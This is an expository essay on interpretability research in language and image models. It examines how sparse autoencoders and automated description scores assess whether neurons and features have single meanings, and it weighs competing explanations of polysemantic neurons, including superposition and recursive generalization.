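Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of its neurons fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained an SAE with 4,096 units on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations. If $a$ is the list of 512 activations at one token, the SAE computes

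$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i\cdot(a-b)+c_i\big), \qquad \hat a = b+\sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The weights $w_i$ determine when unit $i$ fires, and the direction $d_i$ is what the unit adds to the reconstruction $\hat a$ when it does. Training minimises

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most units inactive on any given token. Neither term refers to concepts or to how the network later uses the activations.

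One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated units and neurons without knowing which were which. He formed an interpretation of each one and gave it points:

| What he rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether any misfits among those likelier tokens have clearly smaller effects | 0–1 |
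| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because the single point is available only if some of the more likely tokens don't fit. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median SAE unit scored 12.

To avoid the SoLU experiment's reliance on top examples, Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's and neuron's activation range into 11 equal intervals, sampled examples from every interval and scored each interval separately. Scoring was slow, so the results cover only 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, all rated by one person.

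One feature fires mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 81% of the tokens that activate it but only 0.13% of the training tokens. The share is 98% when the activation is above 5 but only 25% when the feature is barely active, so someone who saw only strong examples would call it perfectly clean. It is still much cleaner than any neuron in the layer. The neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and only one neuron has any Arabic in its top 20 examples.

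*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* uses an SAE to split mixed neurons, including one that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE represented this neuron mainly with two units that each responded to one orientation and a third that responded to both. When the penalty $\lambda$ was larger, the third unit responded less strongly and the other two more strongly. The paper suggests that the third unit may be a failure of the SAE. That is plausible, but how completely the neuron splits still depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

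### A network that has learned nothing

SAE units might get high ratings even if the network has learned nothing, because text contains many regularities that an SAE could find in the activations. Researchers can check for this with a null model, which is a version of the system without the property they want to detect, in this case learning. If the null model gets the same score as the real one on a test, a high score is not evidence of that property.

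Bricken and colleagues made a null model by shuffling the numbers within each of their network's weight matrices, and trained another SAE on the result. Jermyn gave higher ratings to the units from the trained network. But when Claude described the units and predicted their activations, as GPT-4 had done for OpenAI, the median score was higher for the shuffled network. Many of the shuffled network's units fired on just one token, such as "file" or "nature", which made them easy to describe.

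In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to much larger models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the paper's latest revision, from January 2026, they compare five versions of each network. The last column of the table refers to the list of numbers the network first uses to represent each token.

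| Version | Weights | Starting numbers for a token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, starting numbers kept | Random | Learned |
| Randomised throughout | Random | Random, but the same each time |
| Before training | Random | Random, but the same each time |
| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers each time |

For 100 units from each SAE, a language model wrote a description. It then saw passages with some tokens marked, and had to judge from the description whether the marked tokens were ones that activate the unit. The score is an AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and random networks overlap, while the noise control stays near 0.5. Random networks did score lower in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. (Heap and colleagues cite *Towards Monosemanticity* as a case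 in which automated scores did separate trained from random networks. Its appendix reports the reverse for the scores based on activations.)

The noise control helps to explain the result. It keeps all the learned weights and still scores at chance, so what matters for this score is mostly that a token looks the same to the network each time it appears. Random weights don't destroy that consistency. If a list of activations is the sum of a few directions $d_i$ in amounts $z_i$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

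$$W\sum_i z_i d_i = \sum_i z_i\,(W d_i)$$

which is again a sum of a few directions in the same amounts. An SAE can therefore find a unit for "nature" in a network that has learned nothing about nature. The nonlinearities complicate this, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that a small random network preserved such structure and might even sharpen it.

They also measured how a unit's activation is spread over different tokens:

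$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the unit's total activation, within its top examples, that falls on token $t$. A unit that fires only on "nature" has $H=0$, and a unit that responds equally to eight tokens has $H=3$ if the logarithm is base 2. In the trained network $H$ rose from layer to layer, as expected if later units respond to more abstract things. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise. A high $H$ isn't enough by itself, since the noise control had high values too, but a unit that responds to many different tokens and still has an accurate description is hard to get from a random network. The results for the one-layer model are consistent with this. When Bricken and colleagues excluded single-token units, the trained network's units scored higher than the shuffled network's, which did about as well as ordinary polysemantic neurons.

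Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well find more in trained networks than in random ones, but they object to using an average score as proof of this.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

A researcher can also keep the trained network and take the learning out of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set part of each SAE to random values and either froze it or let it move only a little during training. They report these scores for ordinary SAEs and for their partly random ones:

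| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known properties from a few units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The second row shows that a unit can have a coherent activation set without its direction being something the network itself uses. It doesn't show that such sets arise by chance, because two of the three partly random designs constrain only the directions $d_i$ and let the weights $w_i$ learn. Since $w_i$ determines when a unit fires, such an SAE can learn coherent activation sets even if its directions mean nothing. One of these designs also lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning.

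The same researchers built artificial data from 3,200 known features, which let them check the directions. In the more realistic of two versions, three of four SAE designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. These three designs found the most frequent features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

The description score is stable across runs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on one SAE and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. He estimates that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs would be reliable, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is probably real, though small. This stability doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. Chanin checked several other measures against artificial data with known features, but couldn't check this one that way because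 it needs real text.

### Socrates and Los Angeles

The comparisons with random networks concern units that score well without having learned anything. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, from October 2026, is about units that score well despite having two meanings. Its example is a unit that fires on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, which together account for about 0.01% of tokens. Suppose a judge uses the description "Socrates", which omits Los Angeles, to predict whether the unit fires on randomly chosen tokens.

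A sample of 1,000 random tokens has a 90% chance of containing none that activate the unit. In that case, the judge answers "no" every time and is always right, and the description "volcanoes" would score just as well. A sample would need about 30,000 tokens for a 95% chance of including at least one firing, and about 60,000 for the same chance of including Los Angeles, if the two triggers are equally common.

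Many tests therefore add inputs that are known to activate the unit. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which studies a language model designed to keep few neurons active, uses ten active and ten silent examples per neuron. (Neurons in a conventional model with the same loss scored 0.605, where guessing gives 0.5, and the sparse model's neurons scored 43% higher.) On a test like this, the description "Socrates" would miss about five of the ten active examples and score 75%. If Los Angeles caused only a tenth of the firings, the description would miss one example on average and score 95%.

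Adding active examples also makes the sample unrepresentative. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting each example by how common it is in real text. Nearly all the weight then fell on random examples where the unit was inactive, so a description could again score well by predicting zero almost everywhere. Even a few false positives lowered its score sharply.

### Ranking three inputs

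The remedy in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* is called Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation, or DAME. A unit's dominance on an input is its share of all the activation in the SAE:

$$\rho_i=\frac{|f_i|}{\sum_j |f_j|}$$

This matters because a few units do much of the work. In the typical SAE, the ten units that fire most often supply 7.8% of the activation on an input, out of thousands of units. An ordinary average gives each of them no more weight than a unit that hardly ever fires. DAME works as follows:

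1. **Choose units.** Rank the units by average dominance, divide them into quarters, and draw 20 from each.
2. **Describe.** Show a language model the 20 short texts that activate the unit most, and ask for a description of at most 15 words.
3. **Group.** Sort other texts into groups with high, medium and low activation for that unit.
4. **Rank.** Give a judge the description and one text from each group, without the activations, and ask for the order. Repeat this 20 times and count the perfect rankings.

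A guess is right one time in six. Suppose both triggers are equally common in the high and medium groups and absent from the low group. The judge ranks any text that fits the description first and guesses the rest.

| Description | Expected perfect rankings |
|---|---|
| "Volcanoes" | 17% |
| "Socrates" | 29% |
| "Socrates or Los Angeles" | 50% |

The incomplete description now scores lower than the complete one. But a unit that fires only for Socrates would also get 50% with the description "Socrates", because the judge would still have to guess which of two mentions activates it more. DAME can therefore show that a description is incomplete, but it doesn't measure how many meanings a unit has. According to the paper's appendix, a good score shows that the description predicts the unit's behaviour but doesn't prove that the unit has one concept.

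The results cover only units that fire fairly often, because DAME keeps only units that fire in at least 80 texts, and its usual sample is 1,600 texts of 16 tokens each. The unit for Socrates and Los Angeles would fire about three times in that sample, so DAME would never test it.

### How much hidden polysemanticity DAME found

The study covers more than 600 SAEs and more than 28,000 units. The most dominant quarter of units averaged 61.8% perfect rankings, and the other three quarters averaged 64.1%. The dominant quarter did worse in 65% of the SAEs, compared with about half expected by chance. The paper concludes that the units contributing most are systematically less monosemantic. The difference is consistent enough to take seriously but small, at 2.3 percentage points, and both groups scored far above the 17% expected from guessing.

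Its size also depends heavily on the models used as describer and judge. On six SAEs, the researchers combined the original model, Mistral 7B, with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Describer | Judge | Dominant quarter compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | −11.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mistral | −3.3 points |
| Mistral | GPT-5.6 Sol | −4.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | −18.8 points |

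The gap is in the same direction each time, but the largest is almost six times the smallest. For SAEs trained on three larger Qwen3 models, the dominant quarter did worse in only 42% to 50% of cases, which is no evidence of a general pattern. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, it did worse in 75%.

A unit could have a low ranking score because it has several meanings, or because its one meaning is hard to put into words. Some dominant units respond to common grammatical words, and it may be hard to explain briefly why one "the" activates a unit more than another "the" does. Allowing descriptions of up to 60 words did not close the gap, and neither did comparing units that fire equally often. According to the paper, though, the dominant units may still differ from the others in the kind of thing they respond to.

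The researchers also tested DAME on 80 artificial units, each with a correct description and a false one. Both descriptions named the right triggers, but the false one swapped the strong triggers with the medium ones. DAME ranked the correct description higher for all 80 units, a test based on predicting activation levels did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. Yes-or-no tests were unlikely to do well because the two descriptions agree on when the unit fires. The results confirm that DAME uses information about activation strength, as it was designed to.

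Better evidence of mixed meanings comes from artificial data with 128 known concepts, where no language model has to judge anything. For each unit, the researchers found the single concept that best matched its activations, and the best match of the form "either this concept or that one". On new data, the dominant units correlated at 0.45 with the single concept and at 0.62 with the pair. Other units also correlated more strongly with the pair (0.36) than with the single concept (0.27). These SAEs therefore produced units that respond to either of two concepts, but nobody can run the same check on a language model, because its concepts are unknown.

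### What the network does with a unit

All of these scores, including DAME's, compare a description with the inputs that activate a unit, so a high score is evidence only about those inputs. Evidence that the network uses the unit for a single concept must come from the unit's effects.

Bricken and colleagues gave Claude the description it had written for a unit, along with 50 tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next and 50 random ones, and asked which tokens fitted the description. Claude was right 74% of the time for the SAE's units and 58% for neurons. For the shuffled network it was right about half the time, which is chance. This test therefore separated the trained network from the shuffled one, whereas the test based on activations had ranked them the wrong way round. It works because the SAE's training doesn't use the weights that turn activations into predictions. So if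 a unit fires on Arabic script and also makes Arabic characters more likely, that agreement comes from the network.

Removing the Arabic unit's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding units at a high value while the model was writing made it produce text that matched the units' descriptions. These tests are harder to interpret in deeper networks, because later layers process a unit's contribution further, whereas in a one-layer network the unit affects the output almost directly.

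Units' effects on the network's output can also show that two coherent sets of activating examples belong together. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes two units in an SAE trained on a small language model. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but together only seven times. A judge would call them two clean units with different meanings. But their directions are similar (cosine 0.74), and adding either one to the network's activations made the word "aim" more likely by about the same amount after phrases like "Her stated". Both units may signal that a noun is coming. The researchers chose "aim" after exploring this pair and tested only 18 phrases, so showing that the later layers treat the two units alike would require comparing their effects on many more words.

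## Why one neuron answers to several things

Two of Cammarata's language-model neurons are good test cases. One went from detecting "iy" to detecting "diy" and then "do it yourself". The other seemed to respond to Bengali and Base64 web addresses as well as "pr", until he found "pr" words in those too.

At least five explanations could account for a mixed set of examples. Some imply that the neuron really has several meanings, and others that it has one. Different explanations can be true of different neurons in the same network.

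### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks on artificial data to find out when a network stores more features than it has neurons. In one experiment, a network compressed five features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstructed them. It kept only the two most important features when the features were present most of the time, but stored more of them, in overlapping directions, when each was usually absent.

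An invented layer with two neurons shows how this can work for three features:

| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tides | 1 | 0 |
| Violins | 0 | 1 |
| Beetles | 1 | 1 |

If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two activations, the next layer can recover each subject:

$$\text{tides}=\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1-n_2),\quad \text{violins}=\mathrm{ReLU}(n_2-n_1),\quad \text{beetles}=\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1+n_2-1)$$

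These formulas are exactly right for a text about any one subject. Neuron 1's activating examples would still mix texts about tides with texts about beetles, so a judge looking for a shared concept would not find one.

The arrangement fails when a text is about both tides and violins. Both activations are then 1, and the next layer detects beetles instead. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of this research, gives a similar case where a network given "dog" and "heart" together might interpret them as "apple". If tides and violins each appear in one text in 1,000, independently, they appear together in only one in a million. If each appeared in half of all texts, the network would make this mistake in a quarter of them.

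Superposition therefore depends on few features being present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a layer with far more features than neurons, where the number of features active at once is far smaller than the number of neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are natural candidates for sharing, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Features that share a neuron don't have to be related. Unrelated features may even be better suited to sharing, because related subjects tend to appear in the same text.

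The best evidence from real language models comes from two-word phrases. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each respond to "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identifies the phrase, but the sum of the three separates it almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. Suppose "social security" gives each neuron an activation of 2, while an unrelated phrase gives one neuron 5 and the other two 0. The totals are 6 and 5, so a later layer can distinguish the two phrases.

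Phrases suit this scheme because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two of them never occur at once. Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and large negative biases, as their model of superposition predicts. One neuron responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant"), which are hard to connect under one description. The models in the study are small and old by current standards, so superposition may be less common in newer ones, but these findings are good evidence that it happens.

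### Features along other directions

A neuron can also respond to several features when the network has no shortage of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, which it represents by these activations:

$$\text{tides}\to(0.8,\;0.6),\qquad \text{violins}\to(-0.6,\;0.8)$$

Neuron 2 fires for both subjects, so its examples look mixed. But the two directions are at right angles, and the next layer can recover tides as $0.8n_1+0.6n_2$ and violins as $-0.6n_1+0.8n_2$. If a text is about both, the activations are 0.2 and 1.4, and the formulas correctly give 1 for each subject. The features are simply rotated relative to the neurons. (The example needs neurons with negative activations, which many recent language models have.)

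This is polysemanticity without superposition, because a researcher who found the right rotation could describe the layer completely with two directions. In the previous example, no rotation could give each of the three features its own direction.

Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, features are more likely to line up with neurons than with other directions, but nothing guarantees it.

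### Accidental sharing

Two features can also end up on the same neuron by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

In the toy model behind this result, each feature starts with small random weights on all $m$ neurons. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while a penalty on activations reduces each by a fixed amount $\lambda$. A weight of feature $i$ therefore grows only if its size is above

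$$\theta_i=\frac{\lambda}{1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert W_i\rVert^2$ is the sum of the feature's squared weights. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the threshold is 0.1 when that sum is 0.9, and 0.5 when it reaches 0.98. The rising threshold eliminates the smaller weights until one neuron has the feature to itself.

The trouble is that two features may have their largest weights on the same neuron. For any given pair, the probability is $1/m$. In about half of these cases the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and training moves one of them elsewhere. In the other half the signs are opposite, and both features stay. With $n$ features, the expected number of shared neurons is roughly

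$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\times\frac{1}{m}\times\frac{1}{2}\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 neurons, and still about four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of sizes matched the formula well.

In this model, the neuron's two features sit at opposite poles. Someone who read each pole separately, as Cammarata does in his audit of Qwen3-32B, would judge both poles monosemantic, although the neuron has two unrelated meanings.

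The toy data also make accidental sharing unusually easy. Each training example contains exactly one feature, so the network can put two on one neuron and this never hurts its performance. If both features were present, their contributions would cancel and the network would miss both. Real text would sometimes contain both, and training might then separate them.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata once favoured superposition as the main explanation, but now thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one concept and then extends its response to related ones, as a branch grows smaller branches. On this view, concepts share a neuron because they are similar, whereas in superposition unrelated concepts share a neuron because they rarely occur together.

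He uses the "iy" neuron to show how far such extensions can go. "Iy" shares letters with "diy", which means "do it yourself", but without "diy", nothing obvious connects "iy" with "do it yourself".

The last step may happen because the same words, such as "project" or "kit", tend to follow both "diy" and "do it yourself". If the neuron already makes those words more likely after "diy", training can reduce the model's errors by making it fire after "do it yourself" too. Learning this way would be efficient and wouldn't require the network to distinguish letters from meanings.

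However, chains can explain too much. If every concept has 20 close relatives, two steps can reach up to 400 concepts and three steps up to 8,000, so someone who sees only the finished neuron could probably connect many random pairs of concepts. The "iy" case is more convincing because Cammarata reports the intermediate stage and the order in which the responses appeared.

### A missing description

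Finally, the examples may share a property that nobody has noticed. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata thinks networks seem opaque largely because of bad tools and a failure of imagination. The "pr" neuron illustrates this well, since few people can read Base64.

Base64 turns each group of three characters into four letters, digits or symbols. The group "pro" becomes "cHJv". With a space in front, the group is " pr", which becomes "IHBy". The letters "pr" look different depending on where they fall in the group. A person could study a page of such strings closely and see no pattern, even if the neuron's activation depended entirely on the encoded letters.

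A decoded address can contain "pr" by chance, though, so finding it there isn't enough. In English, about one pair of neighbouring letters in 200 is "pr", so a passage of 100 letters has nearly a 40% chance of containing it. The neuron should fire at the characters that encode "pr", and not at similar ones. For example, "tro" becomes "dHJv", which differs from "cHJv", the encoding of "pro", only in its first letter. If the neuron fires equally on both, it probably responds to Base64 in general, which would be a second meaning.

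The Bengali needs a similar check, because "pr" could be in the Bengali word or in its English translation. The Bengali word for "question" is pronounced "proshno", and a common word for "price" is "dam". A neuron that responds to spelling or sound should fire on "proshno", while one that responds to the English translation should fire on "dam". If the neuron fires on both, the single description would be harder to defend.

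*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measured a more ordinary version of the problem, in which a neuron responds to a word regardless of its meaning. It compared neurons' activations on pairs of sentences that used the same word with different meanings, and on pairs that shared a meaning but not a word. Across nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more when the sentences shared a word. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

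A standard score could therefore count a neuron for the word "bank" as evidence of superposition. When the researchers corrected for this in GPT-2, they reclassified an average of about 10% per layer of the neurons that had scored as polysemantic. They consider this figure conservative, but most of those neurons remain unexplained.

A feature can ignore a word's meaning without responding only to that word. One SAE feature in the study treated both senses of 232 words alike, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and fired on 47.5% of all inputs. The paper says this feature encodes word form. It doesn't detect any one word, so it is a poor example of a neuron-like unit with a simple hidden meaning.

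### Telling the explanations apart

The five explanations make different predictions, although some overlap:

| Explanation | Are the groups related? | When do the responses appear? | What happens if both inputs occur together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Not necessarily | In any order | Later layers may confuse them with something else |
| Rotated features | Not necessarily | In any order | Later layers can recover both |
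| Accidental sharing | Only by chance | Both begin early | They cancel, at least in the toy model |
| Recursive generalization | Yes, perhaps only through a chain | One first, then its offshoots | The shared response usually remains useful |
| Missing description | Yes, in a way nobody has noticed | In any order | The shared response usually remains useful |

Researchers could take 200 neurons, each with two groups of examples, and ask judges how closely the two groups are related. They could then pair each group with one from another neuron in the same layer and ask again, without telling the judges which pairs are real. If judges find a connection in 60% of the real pairs and 55% of the shuffled ones, most of the connections reflect the judges' tendency to find them rather than anything about the neurons. A large difference would be evidence against accidental sharing. But a small difference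 wouldn't rule out a missing description, because judges who can't read Base64 would miss cases like "pr".

Several features sharing one neuron can easily be confused with one feature spread across several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a model that represents "athlete" with several neurons. If each neuron covers one sport, only one should fire for a given athlete, whereas in superposition several would fire together. But several would also fire together if the network combines clean features, such as "living", "female" and "plays soccer", so joint firing alone does not prove that any of the neurons is polysemantic.

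Saved copies of a model from different stages of training can show when each response appeared. Recursive generalization predicts that a new response should resemble what the neuron already detects more than what other neurons detect at that stage. Order alone is weaker evidence. Every text that contains "diy" also contains "iy", so a network would probably learn "iy" first under any of the explanations. The same neuron's later response to "do it yourself" is more informative, because that phrase doesn't contain "iy". A survey of many neurons would show whether this pattern is typical.

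Copies of the model saved early in training may need to be close together. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) measured how strongly neurons' weights single out a few words in the vocabulary. In OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, this measure rose sharply early in training. If the first copy is saved after that rise, two responses that appeared one after the other could look as though they had always been together.

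A neuron outputs only one number, so when "pr" and its Base64 version produce the same activation, later layers can't distinguish them using that neuron alone, but they can using other neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* trained simple classifiers on the GPT-2 neurons that ignore a word's sense. These classifiers identified the word about 85% of the time but the sense only 42% of the time, which was near chance. Classifiers trained on the neurons that distinguish senses identified the sense 91% of the time.

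The network can thus represent "the word bank" in one place and "which kind of bank" in another. The "pr" neuron may still have one meaning even if later layers treat English and Base64 differently. It matters more whether those layers use this neuron's output for the same purpose in both cases. In superposition, later layers should combine the neuron with different neurons for different features, as they would with the three "social security" neurons. If "pr" is the shared meaning, many of the same later neurons should use this neuron's output in the same way whether the letters come from English or Base64. In the follow-up to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues sort texts by a neuron's connections, which lets them look for this difference.

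**Interventions.** Researchers can also remove part of a neuron and see which responses survive. Avrahamy and colleagues split a neuron's weights into directions that each pick out a small set of words. If $w$ is the neuron's list of input weights and $v$ is one of these directions, with length 1, they remove it by computing

$$w' = w-(w\cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose $w$ is (3, 4) and $v$ is (1, 0). Removing the $v$ direction from $w$ leaves $w'$, which is (0, 4). The weighted sum for an input of (2, 0) drops from 6 to 0, while the sum for an input of (0, 2) stays at 8. In samples of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, removing a direction mostly eliminated the neuron's response to inputs that matched that direction and barely changed its other responses.

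This is good evidence that the responses depend on separable parts of the weights, but weaker evidence that the responses are unrelated. Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each input to the direction it matched best, which makes a clean separation more likely. They also chose to extract 50 directions from each list of weights, so that number doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has. "Diy" and "do it yourself" consist of different tokens, so a researcher could probably remove one response without the other even if the network uses both in the same way.

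On the evidence so far, the "pr" neuron is more likely than the "iy" neuron to have a single meaning. Its description predicts that it will fire on new words containing "pr", a prediction that could fail and that anyone can test by encoding such a word. The history of the "iy" neuron explains why it fires on "do it yourself", but someone who knew only that it detects "iy" wouldn't have predicted that response. The "iy" neuron seems to have one origin but respond to more than one thing.

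### Circuits made of neurons

Cammarata's account would be more useful if researchers could explain a model's behaviour directly in terms of its neurons. Arora and colleagues tested whether this is possible for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

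They looked for a small set of neurons, a circuit $C$, that accounts for this preference. Let $m$ be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one. They measured the circuit in two ways:

$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{Completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

$m(M)$ is the whole model's result, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when every neuron stays at its average. $m(C)$ is the result when only the circuit's neurons vary normally, and $m(\bar C)$ is the result when only the other neurons do. Suppose the whole model scores 4, the model with every neuron at its average scores 0, the circuit scores 3.8, and the remaining neurons score 0.2. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

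About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect values on both measures. Circuits built from SAE features that performed equally well were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used a layer's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons' activations. Using the activations themselves made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. This is some evidence against rotated features as a general explanation, because if features had no tendency to line up with neurons, the neurons' own directions should offer no such advantage.

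Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their program selected 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting just one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases.

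These results show that neurons can be practical units for explaining behaviour, but they don't show that each neuron has one meaning. The agreement test uses only four kinds of simple sentence. If a neuron in the circuit also responded to Korean dates, that response would never appear in the test, and the circuit would look just as good.

The Dallas circuit also shows that a neuron's role in one task can differ from its description. The description of one neuron in the "Dallas" group is mainly about Houston, and that of one in the "say Austin" group is "words ending in 'un'". Better descriptions might connect Houston and words ending in "un" to the neurons' roles, or the neurons might do several jobs, only one of which the task uses. The circuit would work equally well in either case.

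Small circuits are also compatible with superposition. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs may let a model represent more features without larger circuits. In the invented layer from earlier, a circuit for recognising tides needs only two neurons and works perfectly on texts about a single subject, but one of those neurons, neuron 1, also responds to beetles.

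## What makes a group of examples one concept

A neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if "mammal" counts as a single concept, and two if each species is a separate concept. Both interpretations describe the same activations and differ only in how broadly they define a concept. Dravid and colleagues use this example to explain why they don't give "monosemantic" a fixed definition.

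Their paper, from June 2026, studies how neurons change as models grow. They argue that for this purpose it is enough to compare groups of neurons under one standard. The first group is "Rosetta Neurons", which recur in separately trained models. Two neurons in different models qualify if each is the other's closest match, measured by the correlation of their activations on the same inputs. The second group is neurons without such a match. GPT-5.4 judged whether one visual feature explained all of a neuron's top 20 images, which had the activating regions highlighted. The instructions allowed for features that are hard to name. In larger versions of OpenCLIP, an image model, more of the Rosetta Neurons passed and fewer of the others did.

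A lenient judge is lenient towards both groups, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either percentage alone. Fewer neurons passed as the researchers increased the number of images the judge saw from 2 to 50, but the gap between the groups stayed about the same.

Changing the grain could do more damage. Here are two invented groups of 100 neurons:

| What the neuron responds to | Group A | Group B |
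|---|---|---|
| One species | 50 | 20 |
| Mammals in general | 10 | 60 |
| Unrelated things | 40 | 20 |

If only species count as concepts, 50 neurons pass in group A and 20 in group B. If "mammal" counts too, 60 pass in group A and 80 in group B, so the ranking reverses. Dravid and colleagues gave the judge the same instructions throughout, so their results don't rule out such a reversal.

For language models they used a measure that needs no judge. They compared the direction that a neuron adds to the model's internal state with the direction for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. From these similarities $s_v$, whose average is $\bar s$, they calculated the excess kurtosis:

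$$\kappa=\frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_v (s_v-\bar s)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{V}\sum_v (s_v-\bar s)^2\right)^2}-3$$

The excess kurtosis $\kappa$ is near 0 if the similarities follow a bell curve and large if a few tokens stand out. In the Pythia family of language models, average kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons and stayed near 0 for other neurons. That supports the result from the image models, but kurtosis can't distinguish one concept from two. If one token out of 50,000 has a similarity of 1 and the rest have 0, $\kappa$ is about 50,000. If "dice" and "poetry" both have a similarity of 1, $\kappa$ is still large, at about 25,000.

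### Counting shared properties

Similarity can't replace the choice of a grain if all properties count equally. The "ugly duckling theorem", which Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s, shows that examples then can't be grouped by whether they have more properties in common with each other than with other things.

Take four pictures: a tabby cat, a Siamese cat, a car and a teapot. Treat a property as the set of things that have it. Each picture is either in a set or out of it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible properties, including one that nothing has. The two cats share every property whose set contains both of them:

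- the two cats alone
- the two cats and the car
- the two cats and the teapot
- all four pictures

The tabby and the car also share four properties, since a property that applies to both may or may not apply to the Siamese and may or may not apply to the teapot. With $n$ objects, every pair shares $2^{n-2}$ properties. By this count, a cat resembles a car as much as it resembles another cat, and an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

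"Is the tabby or the car" surely isn't a real property, or at least matters less than "is a cat", but counting shared properties can't explain why.

Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, considers several ways out. Deleting properties can easily fail. If only the sets with one member count, for example, no two pictures share anything, and the cats again resemble each other no more than a cat resembles a car. Blumson prefers to keep every property and give each a weight, equal to 1 minus its "peculiarity" $p$. If nothing can have both $a$ and $b$, then

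$$p(a \text{ or } b)\;\ge\; p(a)+p(b)$$

If the inequality were an equation and the four colours had equal weights, "red or orange" would get the same weight as "yellow or purple", even though red looks much more like orange than yellow looks like purple.

Blumson's account is a promising way to treat neurons that respond to two things. Suppose "knife", "fork", "dice" and "poetry" each have a peculiarity of 0.1. "Knife or fork" could have a peculiarity of 0.2 and a weight of 0.8, while "dice or poetry" could have a peculiarity of 0.7 and a weight of 0.3. That would match Gurnee and colleagues' distinction between faceted and polysemantic neurons. But the inequality would also allow these numbers to be swapped, so somebody still has to supply them. The account doesn't depend on whether the weights are objective or reflect what people find important, which is much of what judges of neurons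 disagree about.

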